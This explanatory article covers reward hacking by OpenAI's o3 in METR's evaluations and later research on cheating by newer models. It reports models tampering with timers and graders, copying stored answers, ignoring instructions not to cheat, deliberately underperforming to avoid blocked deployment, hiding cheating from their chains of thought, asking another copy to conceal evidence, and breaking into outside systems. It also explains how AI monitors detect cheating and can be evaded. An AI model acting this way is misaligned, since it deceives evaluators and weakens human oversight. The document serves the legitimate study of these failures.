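OpenAI reported in the system card that METR caught o3 reward hacking in roughly 1% of all its attempts. The card's one example is a RE-Bench task in which o3 had to make an operation on a graphics chip run as fast as possible. o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. One method was to replace the timing functions so that almost no time appeared to pass, which made the score implausibly high.

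o3 cheated in five of the 24 runs on this task, or 21%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 40%. It therefore cheated much more often on this task than on the average one, though 24 runs are too few to tell how much more. Scoring the successful hacks as zero may have understated o3's ability, because it might otherwise have solved some of those tasks honestly.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, gives a fuller account. o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST and about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. These rates come from an earlier version of o3, but METR saw similar behaviour in the version OpenAI released. In one run, the released model found the correct answer that the test had already computed and submitted it as its own. In another, it changed how the program compared two results so that any answer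 would count as a match. On a programming contest task, it replaced the grader with code that always reported success.

METR suggested several reasons for the gap between the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of cheating. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them in a different scaffold. Access to the scoring program seems the most likely explanation, since all the cheats described above interfered with the scoring.

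The Decoder reported that o3 cheated in 1–2% of test cases, which is compatible with METR's other figures. If 5 of about 200 tasks came from RE-Bench and METR ran every task equally often, rates of 30% on RE-Bench and 0.7% elsewhere would give an overall rate of about 1.4%.

### How METR looked for cheating

RE-Bench scores have no fixed maximum, so a successful hack often produces an impossibly high score. METR's staff read the runs with unusually high scores and found cheating in three groups of tasks. They then read every o3 run in those groups and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed to produce a high score.

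Looking for unusually high scores doesn't work on HCAST, where no score can exceed 1 and a successful cheat looks the same as an honest success. METR instead had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read o3's output and flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms, so staff checked the flagged runs by hand.

METR thinks it may have missed a lot of cheating. It tried both of its detection methods, an AI monitor and a search for high scores, on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two hacks, the monitor alone found two more, and the search alone found one. The monitor therefore caught two of the three hacks that the search found. If it caught the same share on HCAST, o3's true cheating rate there would be about 1% instead of 0.7%. This estimate is based on only three hacks, and some cheating may have escaped both methods.

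The count also depends on what METR classed as cheating. In one task, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere in its environment and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking even though no answers were stored there. It left out another task, in which models often used forbidden operations, because the models might have forgotten the rule.

### Whether o3 knew it was cheating

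In an older case of reward hacking, an AI playing a boat racing game drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. It had no general knowledge of races, so it couldn't have recognised that this was wrong. Newer language models can explain which behaviour their designers would object to, and METR tested whether o3 recognised its own cheating.

After o3 produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention. o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted. The ten answers show that o3 could recognise the cheating when asked, but not that it had considered the user's intention when it made the plan.

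METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat. It used a RE-Bench task in which the model has to speed up a program that trains a language model, added one of four instructions, and ran each version 20 times. Asking o3 to use the intended method, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. In the fourth version, METR said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences. o3 planned to cheat in 14 of those 20 runs, or 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. With so few runs, METR could have missed a modest effect, but it would have noticed if an instruction had nearly stopped the cheating.

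METR acknowledged that the story about the scientists was contrived and that o3 could probably detect this. The model might act differently if the stakes appeared real. OpenAI's filters also blocked some prompts, which METR reran. If the cheating itself triggered the filters, the true cheating rates were higher than those METR measured.

A software engineer later repeated the experiment on the same task, using an AI judge to detect cheating. o3 cheated in all ten runs with the original instructions, and clearer instructions didn't help. It also kept cheating when the engineer rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague. But when the engineer added that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in only three of ten runs. A difference that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The threat of disqualification reduced cheating after requests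 not to cheat had failed, which suggests that o3 understood the rule all along but gave more weight to the score.

METR could also check whether o3's private reasoning matched its behaviour. It wrote a prompt for a language model to estimate how likely a piece of reasoning was to contain reward hacking. OpenAI ran this classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and sent METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones from the rest. METR's staff confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about reward hacking. The chain of thought was terse and often ungrammatical, but people could follow it, and it closely matched o3's visible output.

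This is good evidence that the cases the classifier flagged most strongly did involve cheating, but it is little help in estimating how much cheating the classifier missed. Even if none of the ten random cases had contained any cheating, up to about a quarter of the remaining queries could have.

### Why o3 cheated

METR thinks that o3 learned to cheat during training. o3 got no reward for its scores in METR's tests, so it can't have learned to cheat from them. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns a high score, and cheating sometimes earns one. METR's tasks are probably similar to the ones o3 trained on, so o3 would cheat on them too.

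Later experiments support a version of this explanation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from o3's training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one coding style, while the user or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If a model mainly follows the grader, the two copies should write in opposite styles. They often did, and the effect grew during reinforcement learning. When the documents were about honesty, the late checkpoint's honesty also depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

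These checkpoints had not yet gone through safety training, so the released o3 may follow graders less. However, in a March 2026 study of the same stage of training, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that successful reward hacking had remained very rare. o3 may therefore have learned something more general than a set of cheats, which is to work out how someone will score its answer and aim for that. The researchers found that this kind of reasoning became more common during training, even on tasks where the chains of thought did not get longer.

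METR also considered whether o3 treats the tests as games in which finding an unusual solution is part of the challenge. This is most plausible for cybersecurity tasks, which require hacking. It could explain why the threat of disqualification worked, since players follow the rules of a game. But it fits less well with the fact that o3 answered ten times that its plan went against the user's intention.

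METR wrote in its progress report for that summer that the cheating "is due to misalignment", because the models know that users don't want it and cheat anyway. The evidence for misalignment in this limited sense is fairly strong, at least on the tasks where o3 admitted that it had gone against the user's wishes, but it doesn't show that o3 had a hidden goal of its own.

Researchers debated that possibility in the comments on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a forum post about a very simple test in which the model has to output a number. A hint in the text suggests that the grader rewards a different kind of number from the one the instructions ask for. A late training checkpoint of o3 sometimes followed the hint even after the researchers told it that doing so would be misaligned. When they warned it that people would review its reasoning, it sometimes concluded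 that they were bluffing. The released o3 followed the hint less often.

One commenter argued that only a model that cares about little beyond its score on the current task would cheat so openly, because a model with a secret long-term plan would avoid giving itself away. One of the researchers disagreed, arguing that developers rarely retrain a model or delay its release over such behaviour, so even a scheming model would have little reason to avoid it. The researcher concluded that "we can't tell what it is", but doubted that a model of o3's ability could pursue a hidden long-term goal coherently.

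The best-supported explanation is that training gave o3 a general tendency to seek high scores, often even when it could tell that the user wanted something else. A hidden goal isn't needed to explain METR's findings, but they can't rule one out.

### Why the cheating raised the question of sandbagging

OpenAI's summary of METR's work discusses sandbagging immediately after the cheating. A model that raises its score against the testers' wishes might also deliberately lower it if a low score would benefit it. This would be much harder to notice because a deliberate failure looks like an ordinary one, whereas a faked result can look impossibly good. So it is only weakly reassuring that METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs.

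A model that seeks high scores has a reason to fail only if failing benefits it. OpenAI and Apollo Research created such a situation by telling o3 that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. The released model deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% earlier in its training. The researchers thought it did so at least partly because of the prospect of blocked deployment or restricted capabilities.

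If o3 had deliberately failed 10.8% of METR's runs at random, its true time horizon would have been about two hours instead of an hour and a half, which is well within METR's margin of error. Selective sandbagging would be more serious, because a model that failed only the longest or most dangerous tasks could hide much more of its ability.

### Why METR warned against punishing it

METR called the cheating it had seen fairly benign, if annoying. o3 described its tricks openly, and the programs it wrote by cheating usually failed in obvious ways. METR was more worried about the consequences for research. Developers hope to use AI to research how to make AI safe, but success in that research is harder to measure than, for example, the speed of a program. Cheating could therefore slow safety research more than it slows the development of more capable models.

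METR warned that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating during training also rewards any cheating that the monitor misses. The model may then learn to cheat more subtly or to leave the evidence out of its chain of thought. OpenAI had already found that training against cheating can have this effect. METR preferred to use the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring and fix those instead. It added that if the blatant cheating disappeared, developers would need to look harder to make sure that the model had really stopped cheating.

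*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes another approach, inoculation prompting. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so that when it cheats, it is at least following instructions. Anthropic found that models that learn to cheat also become more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research, and inoculation prompting reduced this effect. The method has gaps, though, and researchers don't fully understand why it works.

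### From o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating was a small correction in METR's evaluation of o3. Fourteen months later, it made the main result of another evaluation unusable. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

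| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

No way of scoring the cheating runs gives a reliable result. If METR counts a cheating run as a failure, it assumes the model couldn't have solved the task without cheating. If it leaves the run out, it has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this capable. If it counts the run as a success, it credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

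METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported fairly open misbehaviour, because this meant OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported already showed signs of this, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

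Questioning o3 and reading its reasoning had both given METR useful evidence, but these methods were becoming less reliable. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined five newer models on hacking tests with strict rules about what they could attack. All five tried to cheat, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 60 of 475 runs (12.6%), according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their chains of thought.

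The cheating had also become more dangerous. When a setup error made a task impossible, one model that AISI tested ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models were apparently also trying to cheat on a test when they broke into Hugging Face that same month. METR's description of o3's cheating as fairly benign doesn't fit these cases.

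By December 2026, some models rarely cheated on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of tests from the security startup Gray Swan that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. An older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

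These rates aren't comparable with the 1% for o3 because Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios of its own and defines cheating more broadly. For example, it counted an agent that freed up storage by deleting a large file another team was still using. But all the models Gray Swan tested faced the same scenarios, so the wide range of rates suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. It is less clear whether the low rates would stay low on harder work, since Rogero cites a benchmark on which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on more difficult versions.
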